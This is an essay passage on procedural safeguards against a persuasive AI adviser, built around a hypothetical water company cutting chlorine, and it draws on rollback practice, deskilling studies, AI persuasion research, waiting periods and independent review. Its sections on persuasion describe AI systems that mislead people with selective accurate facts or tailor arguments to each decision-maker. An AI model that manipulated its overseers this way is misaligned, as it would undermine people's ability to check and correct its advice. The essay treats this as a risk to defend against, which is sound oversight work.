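Waiting can also do permanent harm. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where acting early may waste money that can't be recovered, but delay allows irreversible warming. If the by-products in the water are dangerous, people can't undo another year of drinking them either.

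### Keeping the old system usable

The most direct safeguard is to keep the old system running beside the new one. *Use staggered deployment and release strategies*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a software version of this. Engineers maintain two identical copies of a system, update the idle one, test it, and then move customers' traffic to it, keeping the previous version in case they need it. The water company could leave its larger pumps connected and full of chlorine for at least a year after each works changes over. This costs money, and the old pumps need regular use or they may fail when they are needed.

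Staff should also practise going back. In AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, the engineer Sandeep Pokkunuri describes how Amazon tests this before it releases a change:

1. Engineers install the new version on about half of the test servers, so that old and new have to work together.
2. They install it on the rest.
3. They return all the servers to the old version in the same gradual way.

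Each stage lasts long enough for every function to run at least once. Some earlier tests had missed problems because the two versions never ran together. In one test, each service had only one server. In another, engineers updated every server at once to save time.

On an ordinary day, the company could tell the operators at a trial works to restore the old chlorine dose, and time how long it takes to reach the farthest tap. If it takes four days instead of the planned two, the company will have found this out without making anyone ill. It should repeat the test in August, and when the most experienced operator is on holiday.

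Permission for the lower dose should also expire, as exceptions to the slow route do. Unless the director renews it, ordinary code returns the pumps to the old setting on a fixed date. The director therefore has to find a reason to continue, and people who have doubts don't have to win an argument with the adviser to restore the old dose.

Expiry dates do little if people renew everything by habit. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Congress may have had good reasons, but an expiry date can't guarantee that people will reconsider a decision. The company could require measurements taken since the last renewal before it renews again. It also has to make sure the automatic return is safe, since a sudden increase in chlorine may loosen deposits in old pipes.

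Finally, someone must be able to reverse the change without asking permission, even when no stopping rule applies. AWS's *Plan for unsuccessful changes* describes what happens when nobody has settled this beforehand. In one example, an update makes a system unstable while people are using it, and staff have to choose between interrupting those users and hoping the trouble passes. In another, part of a network stays unreachable while staff decide what to do. The water company should name one engineer on each shift who may restore the old dose at once and explain later. That engineer's reputation shouldn't depend on the change succeeding.

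### How the way back closes unnoticed

A change can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Pokkunuri writes that when Amazon's engineers can't return to an old version of their software, the most common reason is a change in how programs store or exchange data. For example, a new version may start compressing the files it saves. If engineers then bring back the old version, it can't read the compressed files.

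Amazon's usual solution has two steps. Engineers first update every server to read both the old format and the new one, and only later have the servers write in the new one. They can undo either step by itself, but after the second they can't go straight back to the original program, because it can't read the new format. They usually wait a few days between the steps in case the first one causes trouble. A water company that let its AI adviser reorganize the dosing records could likewise find that its old control program can't read them, and so lose the use of that program without anyone having decided to retire it.

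Suppliers can also make a change harder to reverse. If 60 works buy a third less chlorine, the supplier may shut its nearest depot, and returning to the old dose would then take weeks instead of hours. The company may also come to depend on the adviser's developer. Once the control software works with only one adviser, switching will be expensive, even if the developer raises its price or withdraws the product. A contract that reserves extra chlorine and a yearly test of the works without the adviser would reduce both risks.

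Information is harder to recover. Suppose the adviser asks for detailed maps of the pipes and their weak points, and the company sends them to the developer. The company can cancel the contract the next day, but it can't make anyone forget the maps. Limiting the trial to one site doesn't help if the maps cover the whole network, so the company should treat disclosure as irreversible even when the trial is small.

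A trial can also give people reasons to oppose going back, even when going back is still possible. If the director once allows an expansion without summer data, the next manager will cite that precedent and ask for the same treatment. If the company passes its savings on to customers, restoring the old dose will mean raising their bills.

### When people lose the skill

People may also become worse at a task they now do with AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of examinations prevent more cancers.

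In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. After its introduction, the AI was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on days when it was off in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

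Before they started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The plausible range for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, below the original rate, but that difference could have been due to chance.

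There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI, so another change that winter may explain it. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, raising their total examinations from 795 to 1,382. The largest falls happened at the two centres with the highest starting rates, as would be expected if those rates had been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause and treats the finding as an early signal.

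A larger trial in Norway found no lasting loss in polyp detection. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a less established measure than adenoma detection. The rate was 29.7% before the AI, 31.5% with it and 30.0% after its removal. Among the six experienced doctors it was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, and none of these differences was significant.

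The two studies tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors work without AI for a while. AI also may not have caused the Polish decline at all. Longer studies don't easily settle the question. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* presents a study by Okumura and colleagues as encouraging, but that study lasted three years, long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

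Even a temporary loss of skill could be serious for the water company. If the adviser fails during a hot week, the operators, like the Polish doctors on a day without AI, have to set the doses that afternoon, before their skills have had time to return.

Some skills are not worth keeping. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, that doctors may move their attention to other parts of the examination when a reliable tool takes over one part. They think this becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the tool breaks or misleads them. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. The water company could have each operator set the doses unaided for one day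 a month, with a colleague checking the settings before they reach the pumps.

### Small steps as a persuasion technique

Someone who distrusts the adviser may object to gradual adoption altogether, since salespeople also begin with small requests. A company that would have refused to cut chlorine at 60 works might agree to one, then five, then 20, and end up changing all 60 without ever really deciding to.

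Psychologists call this the *foot-in-the-door* technique. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front gardens. Only 17% of those asked outright agreed, compared with 76% of those who had first been asked to display a three-inch sign about safe driving.

Later studies found much weaker effects. Reviews that pool them report an average correlation of about 0.15 to 0.17, roughly equivalent to an earlier small request raising agreement from 42% to 58%. Arthur Beaman and colleagues found in 1983 that nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite effect. The technique probably works, but not reliably, and most of the evidence concerns strangers asking for favours.

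A successful trial should also make people more willing to take the next step, because it has given them evidence. But they may become more willing than the evidence justifies. After a month without problems, the director may feel comfortable with the lower dose even where nobody has tested it.

Bad results can increase commitment as well. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, 240 business students played executives dividing research money between parts of a company. Some made an initial investment, learned that it had gone badly and then received another $20 million to allocate. They gave about $13 million of it to the part they had already chosen. Students who had seen good results, or who had inherited someone else's decision, gave about $8–9 million.

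This is *escalation of commitment*, the tendency to put more into a failing decision to justify it. The students were only playing a role, and investing more in a struggling project is sometimes correct. But if an adviser explained a bad month and proposed a longer trial, managers would already want to believe that their first decision was sound. In a later experiment, Itamar Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people escalated less when they had set minimum targets in advance, which supports writing the stopping rule before the trial.

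### Measuring from the starting point

When sorting advice, the company already measures each cut from the dose it used before it had an adviser. If it also does this at every step of a trial and limits the total change, it can keep the benefits of small steps. The limit matters because small increases in risk compound. Twelve successive cuts that each raise the chance of an outbreak by a tenth more than triple it.

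American rules for medical devices include a similar comparison. A manufacturer must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a new application, called a 510(k), if a change to certain devices could significantly affect their safety or effectiveness. Smaller changes don't require one, but the FDA explained in earlier guidance that the manufacturer should compare each altered device with the version the agency last cleared, even after several small changes. AGG's *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*, a law firm's summary of the 2017 guidance, adds that manufacturers should assess multiple changes both separately and together.

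The water company should review changes together because a limit on chlorine alone is easy to get around, even by accident. The adviser might recommend slightly less chlorine, slightly less frequent filter cleaning and slightly fewer water samples. Each change could stay within its own limit, yet together they could let bacteria grow and make them harder to detect. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) also asks manufacturers to look for unintended effects, such as a new sterilization method weakening a device's material. One person at the water company should therefore keep a single list of every change that affects water safety.

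Each new proposal would then state the change since the last step, the total change since before the company had an adviser, and how much more change the limit allows. The company might allow a total cut of 10% until it has tested a larger one in summer. A proposal to go from 9% to 11% would look tiny compared with the previous step, but it would cross the limit and require a decision about the whole 11%. The director would have to ask whether the company would accept an 11% cut if someone first proposed it today.

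The starting point can still drift if each approval resets it. In 2013 Brent Ardaugh and colleagues traced the history of a metal hip implant that its manufacturer had recalled in 2010. The FDA had cleared it without a clinical trial because it was similar to earlier devices, which the agency had linked to still older ones in a chain going back about five decades. Comparing the implant with its immediate predecessors had not shown how its new combination of parts would behave in patients.

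New filters or a new water source could make the company's original dose unsuitable, so the company shouldn't treat that dose as permanent. It can adopt a new starting point after a full trial, but it should include the old figure in every later proposal and have someone other than the adviser calculate the total.

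## Waiting before acting

Suppose the adviser has just answered every question at a meeting, and an hour later the director is ready to approve the next cut in chlorine. A waiting period would forbid the signature until a fixed date. The delay can help in three ways, and each takes a different length of time:

- *Emotion passes.* Talk of savings may have excited the director, or talk of by-products may have caused alarm. A night or two may be enough.
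- *Persuasion fades.* Even calm people forget arguments and drift back towards what they thought before. This takes weeks or months.
- *New evidence arrives.* A laboratory result may take only a day, but engineers may need a whole summer to find out what grows in the old main.

### How quickly AI persuasion fades

Most experiments on AI persuasion are one-off, and many just ask people to rate a single message. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends following people for longer to find out whether the effects last. A few research teams have done so.

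Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had people in the UK discuss political issues with AI models that argued for one side. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion. The middle of that range is 39%. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion every day, which is called exponential decay, then

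share left after *t* days = 0.39^(*t*/30)

Half of the effect would be gone after about 22 days. After three days, the usual waiting period in American consumer law, 91% would remain.

Some of the effect lasts much longer than this formula predicts. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked with AI models, debaters and canvassers, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again. Five to ten months had passed, nearer ten for most people. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, so about 14% was left. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be chance. The AI's effect on charitable giving was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

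If the AI's effect on opinions decayed steadily, less than 1% of it would remain after five months and practically nothing after ten. The table compares steady decay with a formula in which 14% of the effect never fades and the rest decays steadily.

| Length of wait | Share left under steady decay | Share left if 14% never fades |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 91% | 90% |
| 14 days | 64% | 62% |
| 30 days | 39% | 39% |
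| 90 days | 6% | 16% |
| 300 days | Under 0.01% | 14% |

The choice of formula hardly matters for short waits but matters a great deal for long ones, because a company that assumed steady decay would expect a three-month wait to remove nearly all of the persuasion.

The table is only a rough guide. It combines two studies that used different AI models and issues, and the researchers did not preregister the longer follow-up. Nobody measured opinions in the first few days, when people often forget fastest, so a three-day wait might remove more than a tenth of the effect. The figures are also averages, so a company with one director can't rely on them. If 39% of an effect remains, everyone may have kept some of it, or about four people in ten may have kept all of it while the others went back to their old view.

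Other AI-induced changes have faded more slowly or not at all. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from total well-being. People moved towards their chatbot's way of thinking, and much of the change remained two weeks later. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations on the rule-based measure and from 0.98 to 0.73 on the other, though Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight. These declines, 41% and 26%, are not far from the 36% expected over two weeks if the decay were steady.

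The effect did not fade in a smaller experiment, reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). In it, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. When a chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 about two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. The changes over those two weeks could easily be due to chance, though Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway, but the researchers report checks that ruled out this explanation.

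Conversations with AI can also have lasting benefits. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which a reflective conversation with an AI raised intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong. The gain was just as large after 14 days.

In a 2024 study that may be the most relevant to the chlorine, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the reduction was just as large two months later. The AI had given these people specific facts about a specific claim. Beliefs based on such facts may last longer than opinions on government policy, and the adviser's case for less chlorine consists largely of specific facts.

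Fading also helps the company only if the engineers stop believing wrong recommendations faster than right ones. In the earlier calculation, they found 190 right and 640 wrong recommendations convincing, so each had about a 23% chance of being right. If they still believe 60% of both kinds after a month, 114 right and 384 wrong ones remain, and the chance is still 23%. If they still believe 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, it rises to 31%. The follow-up studies can't show which case is closer to the truth, because they mostly measured political and moral opinions, which have no agreed right answer.

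### Cancelling and confirming

Consumer law has used short waits for about sixty years. A 1964 British law gave people who bought goods on instalments a few days to cancel, because lawmakers worried about overbearing salesmen. Michigan passed a similar law the next year, and in the 1970s a federal rule gave Americans three days to cancel most purchases from door-to-door sellers.

Very few customers cancel a purchase during a cooling-off period. In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, Sovern (2014) surveyed American businesses that had to offer the right to cancel, most of them home-improvement contractors. Of the 155 that said they gave customers the written notice, 35% reported that nobody ever cancelled within the three days, and nearly three quarters said 2% or fewer did. Only about one in ten of the businesses his team called agreed to answer, and none sold purely door to door.

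A low cancellation rate could mean that customers are happy. Sovern describes a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers in which nobody had used the right to cancel, and 78% of the buyers were very satisfied. In addition, 82% had not received the goods until after the three days were over, so they could reconsider the salesman's argument but couldn't look at what they had bought. The water company would have the same problem if its wait ended before the laboratory results came back.

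Customers seem more likely to cancel when sellers tell them about their right to do so. Among sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One seller admitted not mentioning it in case it gave customers the idea of cancelling.

A law can instead require buyers to confirm a purchase before it binds them. In 1968 the US House of Representatives voted for a version of this, which would have made lenders disclose their terms three days before a borrower pledged a home as security. House and Senate negotiators replaced it with a right to cancel afterwards and did not explain the change in their report. Two years later the National Consumer Law Center proposed a model law under which a purchase made away from the seller's premises would bind the buyer only after the buyer confirmed it in writing.

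The two rules can produce opposite results. In an Australian experiment by Paul Harrison and Josh Newton, 240 people had chosen $1 and a chance to win $25 over a certain $2. WEstjustice's *Knock it off* (2017), a report by a community legal centre, explains what happened next to three groups of 60 people:

- One group could switch to the $2 within 48 hours by getting in touch. Nobody did.
- Another had to get in touch within 48 hours to keep their choice. Nobody did, so they all received the $2.
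- A third received an email asking them to confirm. About 30% did, and the rest received the $2.

The study's design and Harrison's own article about it suggest that 30% of the third group confirmed, although Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016) treats the 30% as people who changed their minds.

No one in the first two groups did anything, so the rule alone decided whether everyone or no one kept the original choice. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that people reconsider when they have to confirm, but it does show that a confirmation rule protects those who don't reconsider. It also shows a drawback, because some people whose gamble was cancelled may still have wanted it. With only a dollar or two at stake, few had much reason to reply, so WEstjustice recommends testing such a rule in one industry first.

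Harrison proposes in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that a sale made in the home should lapse unless the buyer confirms it 24 to 48 hours later, with no contact from the seller in between. Australia introduced a similar rule for vocational courses in 2016, after aggressive selling wasted billions of dollars of public money. Colleges must wait two business days after a student enrols before accepting a request for a government loan. Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, has also recommended that buyers confirm unsolicited sales. Its *Misleading and high pressure unsolicited sales practices widespread* reports that only 63% of people who had bought something this way said the salesperson had told them they could cancel.

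A right to cancel can even help a salesperson close a deal. Consumer Action Law Centre's *Cooling off doesn't work* describes sales staff who reassure hesitant customers that the agreement isn't binding, knowing that hardly anyone will cancel. An adviser could similarly persuade a doubtful director to sign by truthfully saying that operators can always restore the old chlorine dose.

### Waits for handguns and operations

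Several American states make people wait a few days for a handgun, mainly to let rage or despair pass. A short wait could save lives because guns are so deadly. About 90% of suicide attempts with a firearm are fatal, compared with 53% by hanging, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*.

Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin estimated in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (2017) that waiting-period laws reduce gun homicides by about 17%. They compared states as their laws changed from 1970 onwards, and separately studied a 1994 federal law that temporarily imposed a waiting period in some states. The second comparison showed a similar fall in homicides and a fall of about 6% in gun suicides (*Waiting periods reduce deaths from guns, study suggests*, 2017).

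A later study found much less. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) examined ten types of state gun law together, using deaths from 1979 to 2019.

| Deaths | Estimate from 2017 | Estimate from 2024 | Plausible range in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun homicides | 17% lower | 1% lower | 13% lower to 14% higher |
| Gun suicides | 6% lower | 2% lower | 9% lower to 6% higher |
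| All gun deaths | – | 5% lower | 12% lower to 4% higher |

All gun deaths fell by more than either homicides or suicides, which looks odd. The researchers estimated the three effects separately, and all three are imprecise. They also assumed at the outset that a single law rarely changes deaths by more than about 20% in either direction, which pulls uncertain estimates towards zero.

The 2024 figures still deserve more weight. States often pass several gun laws at around the same time, and Schell and colleagues accounted for the others when they estimated the effect of waiting periods. They also registered their main comparisons in advance. A 17% fall in homicides lies outside their plausible range, but a modest fall in suicides remains possible. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* cites a review that found "moderate evidence" for such a fall.

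Even a clear fall wouldn't show that cooling off was the reason, because the delay may work by giving someone time to run checks. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* points out that the wait also lets the police find out whether someone is buying a gun for a person who isn't allowed to own one.

Some transplant centres also ask people who offer a kidney to wait between the medical tests and their final consent, and a donor can withdraw at any point before surgery. There is little evidence on whether the wait changes many decisions.

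The harms of waiting are clearer for sterilization in the United States. After doctors had sterilized poor women without proper consent, the federal government issued a rule in 1978 for patients whose operations it pays for. They normally have to sign a consent form between 30 and 180 days before the operation. In 2010 Andrea Thurman and Tracy Janecek reported on women who had asked for sterilization after giving birth but had not received it. Nearly half were pregnant again within a year, about twice the rate among women who had not asked. The 30-day rule was only one of several possible reasons for the missed operations. Nobody knows how many women the rule has saved from an operation they didn't want, so it is hard to say whether 30 days is the right length.

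### Correcting a false belief

If persuasion fades slowly, the company can use the wait to look for counterarguments. Four experiments with 3,996 Americans offer some encouraging evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked each person to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. Afterwards, the researchers debriefed the participants the AI had misled, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation.

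In the first experiment, arguing for the theory raised average belief by 13.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The correction then lowered it by 19.2 points, so people ended up believing the theory less than at the start. Corrections also reversed the effect in the later experiments. One participant's confidence that the government was spreading "chemtrails" to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction.

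The water company would face a harder task than the researchers did. The researchers corrected people immediately, before they had time to get used to the new belief or act on it. They also told people that the AI had deliberately misled them, which gave them a strong reason to doubt everything it had said. The researchers could identify the false claims, but the engineers have no list of them and perhaps no reason to think the adviser is dishonest.

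An adviser can mislead people without making a false claim. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate information, its effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points. Sometimes the AI ended up arguing against the theory, but at other times it misled people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. An adviser could likewise give accurate figures for the new filters and never mention the old main. Checking each figure would reveal no errors, so the person who prepares the contrary case has to look for what the adviser left out.

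The case against a recommendation can also be too persuasive. In the first experiment, the AI changed people's beliefs about as much when it argued against a theory as when it argued for one. If the company asks a second AI to argue against the chlorine advice, the director may reject good advice just because the argument against it came last. The case against should therefore consist mainly of facts and tests that the engineers can check, such as how long water stands in the old main in August.

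### A waiting period for the chlorine

These results suggest a procedure for any step that could cause serious and permanent harm:

1. *Record the starting point.* Each engineer who has heard the argument writes down how confident they are that the advice is right, the main reasons, and what would change their mind.
2. *Set the date by the evidence.* The wait lasts until particular results are due, such as four weeks of samples from the test pipe. The adviser can't shorten it.
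3. *Keep the adviser silent on the subject.* It may continue to recommend pump repairs, but it doesn't discuss chlorine with the engineers or the director.
4. *Prepare the contrary case.* A member of staff who has not read the adviser's argument spends the wait looking for missing facts, earlier failures and places where a lower dose would be most dangerous.
5. *Ask for a fresh decision.* On the date, a clerk asks the director whether to go ahead, in a form that presents both answers equally. If the director doesn't answer within a week, the proposal lapses and the old dose stays.

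The clerk's question matters because nobody in Harrison's experiment confirmed without a reminder. Without a reminder, the company could lose good advice because the director was busy. The director should also have to give reasons based on information that arrived during the wait, since an automatic "yes" would provide no protection.

The silence matters because each new conversation could renew the persuasion. Suppose the effect has a half-life of 22 days, but the engineers talk to the adviser about chlorine once a week and each conversation fully restores it. The effect would then never fall below about 80% of its full strength, however long the company waited. Nobody has tested this assumption, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future studies.

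Silence is a problem if the adviser detects something important, such as a failed filter. The company can let it send a short factual notice to the laboratory, which checks the claim before anyone passes it to the director. Notices that call for more chlorine or for stopping the trial don't need to wait for this check, and neither do the emergency actions the company agreed in advance.

The company also has to keep people from acting on the advice before the wait is over. If a manager sells the large dosing pumps in the second week because approval seems certain, the director will be confirming a decision that others have already begun to carry out. Nobody should sign a contract, announce a saving or change a budget until the director has confirmed the decision.

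The wait need not add much time to a trial. The waiting period can run while staff collect samples, so that the company makes its fresh decision on the day it would have decided about expansion anyway. A separate wait is more useful for steps that nobody can try on a small scale, such as sending the adviser's developer detailed maps of every weak point in the pipes. Without a trial to reveal mistakes, the company has to rely more on the wait and the contrary case to find them. As with any delay, the company should compare the errors it expects to catch with the benefits it postpones.

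### When waiting does not help

Waiting does not by itself correct a false belief that lasts. The engineers may even trust the belief more after a month because it survived the wait. That would be a mistake unless somebody tested it in the meantime, because a director who still agrees after 30 days without any testing has shown only that the argument was memorable.

People may also spend the time convincing themselves. Harrison notes that people value something more once they feel they own it, and that admitting a mistake takes mental effort. In the 1970s the psychologist Abraham Tesser found that just thinking about a subject for a few minutes often made people's opinions more extreme in the direction they already leaned. The effect was stronger when they knew enough about the subject to think of more reasons. Engineers know a lot about water, so a month of private thought could make them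 more certain without giving them any new information.

Asking people to be fair doesn't seem to help much. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people mixed evidence on the death penalty. Those told to be unbiased still judged the evidence in favour of their own side. The bias largely disappeared among people who had to ask whether they would have rated each study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Before the engineers call a month of clean samples from the trial convincing, they can likewise ask whether they would have accepted a month of bad ones or blamed the tap.

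## Review by several people

An engineer can question her own reasoning for a month and still overlook the old main if she has never worked on it. A colleague who once repaired a leak there might think of it immediately. The company could ask several people to review each step of the chlorine plan. The added safety depends more on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes than on how many reviewers there are.

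### How a shared error defeats a panel

Suppose each of three reviewers misses 30% of bad advice. If their errors are independent, meaning that one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, all three miss 2.7% of it (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

Now suppose that 20% of bad recommendations come with an argument that fools all three. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall, so each misses 12.5% of the remaining recommendations through ordinary oversights. The share that all three miss is

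0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20.2%

Each reviewer still misses 30%, but the panel now misses 20%, more than seven times as much as before. Adding seven more reviewers who heard the same argument would not change the panel's rate, but adding one who also misses 30%, and whose errors are unrelated to the argument, would lower it to about 6%.

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. People often remember the effect of group size but forget that it depends on independent votes.

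### Majority, unanimity and veto

The company also needs a rule for combining the reviewers' answers. It could adopt advice when any one reviewer approves, when most approve, or only when all approve, which gives every reviewer a veto. The table assumes that each reviewer also wrongly rejects 10% of good advice, independently of the others.

| Rule for three reviewers | Bad advice approved, independent errors | Bad advice approved, shared error | Good advice rejected |
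|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can approve | 65.7% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Majority | 21.6% | 23.4% | 2.8% |
| Any one can veto | 2.7% | 20.2% | 27.1% |

If reviewers make independent errors, letting any one of them veto a recommendation stops nearly all the bad advice but also rejects 27% of the good. If they share an error, the veto rejects just as much good advice but stops little of the bad, because the same faulty argument persuades all of them and nobody objects.

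Of the 1,000 surprising recommendations in the earlier example, 200 are right. If the reviewers share an error, moving from a majority vote to a veto blocks 26 more bad recommendations and 49 more good ones. The veto is then barely worthwhile if adopting a bad recommendation loses 200 units and adopting a good one gains 100. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the veto is clearly worthwhile, because it blocks 151 more bad recommendations and still only 49 more good ones.

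The company can also make a veto less final by having it send the advice back for another test. A reviewer who objects would name the measurement needed to settle the objection, such as chlorine levels at the far end of the old main in August.

### The unilateralist's curse

The first row of the table shows what happens when one person's approval is enough. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each take a step that affects everyone. If each person acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group, because only one person has to overestimate the benefits.

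Suppose the managers of the 60 works could each cut the dose without asking anyone, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the adviser's argument. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one of them would make the cut would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If the argument fooled either all the managers or none, the chance would stay at 5%. But an adviser that tailors its argument to each manager has closer to 60 separate chances to succeed.

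Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding lower. Similarly, when 59 colleagues have read the advice and left the dose alone, a manager can treat their inaction as evidence against the advice. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse does not affect every kind of agent.

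Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit history doesn't clearly support the principle. Many discoveries and reforms began with someone who ignored general disapproval.

One person at the water company can already stop a trial or raise the dose alone, but cutting the dose should need other people's agreement. The company can set different rules for raising and cutting the dose without forming a view on all of history.

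### Double checks in hospitals

Nurses in many hospitals must have a colleague check certain drugs before giving them to a patient. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that a second check reduces errors. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked double checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule.

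*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) suggests a reason. Observers in a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these, and nurses nearly always made one. However, only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was *primed*, meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

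Mandatory double checks did not significantly reduce errors. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about whether independent checks work.

Nurses chose to make a second check for 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the rules didn't require one, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416. This may be because people pay more attention to a check they have decided to make, or because more careful nurses ask for more checks.

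Simulation results are also mixed. In one study, 43 pairs of nurses treated a mock patient after researchers had planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Among nurses giving a drug that required a double check, all caught the wrong drug but only 33% caught the wrong dose. Among those giving a drug that required a single check, 54% caught the wrong drug and 9% caught the wrong dose. The two groups gave different drugs, which may explain some of the difference.

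In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, a double check could have stopped 29 errors, but all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists common reasons nurses skip checks, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a free colleague and a belief that the risk is low. It recommends focusing the requirement on higher-risk situations and giving nurses the time and staff to check properly. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organization, similarly supports using independent checks "judiciously".

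The water company can easily prime its own reviewers. An engineer who asks a colleague "Can you confirm that a third less is safe here?" has already revealed the answer she expects. She would learn more by giving the colleague the measurements and asking what dose they would choose.

### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast-cancer screening has better evidence because doctors eventually learn which women had cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that in many programmes, including Germany's, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a conference may settle disagreements.

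A Dutch programme tested how much independence between reviewers matters. Over two years and 87,487 mammograms, it told the second radiologist what the first had decided only in alternate months. Either radiologist could refer a woman for more tests.

Screening found 83% of the cancers when the second radiologist did not know the first decision, compared with 76% when the second radiologist knew it. Keeping the decision secret also sent more women for further tests, 3.3% instead of 2.8%, and most of the additional referrals were false alarms. A veto involves the same tradeoff, since it catches more problems but also stops more harmless cases.

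Even independent readers make some of the same errors. German screening detected only about 70–72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016 despite double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Some tumours barely show on a mammogram, so two people reading the same image can both miss them. Similarly, three engineers who study records from the new pipes can all miss a problem with the old main.

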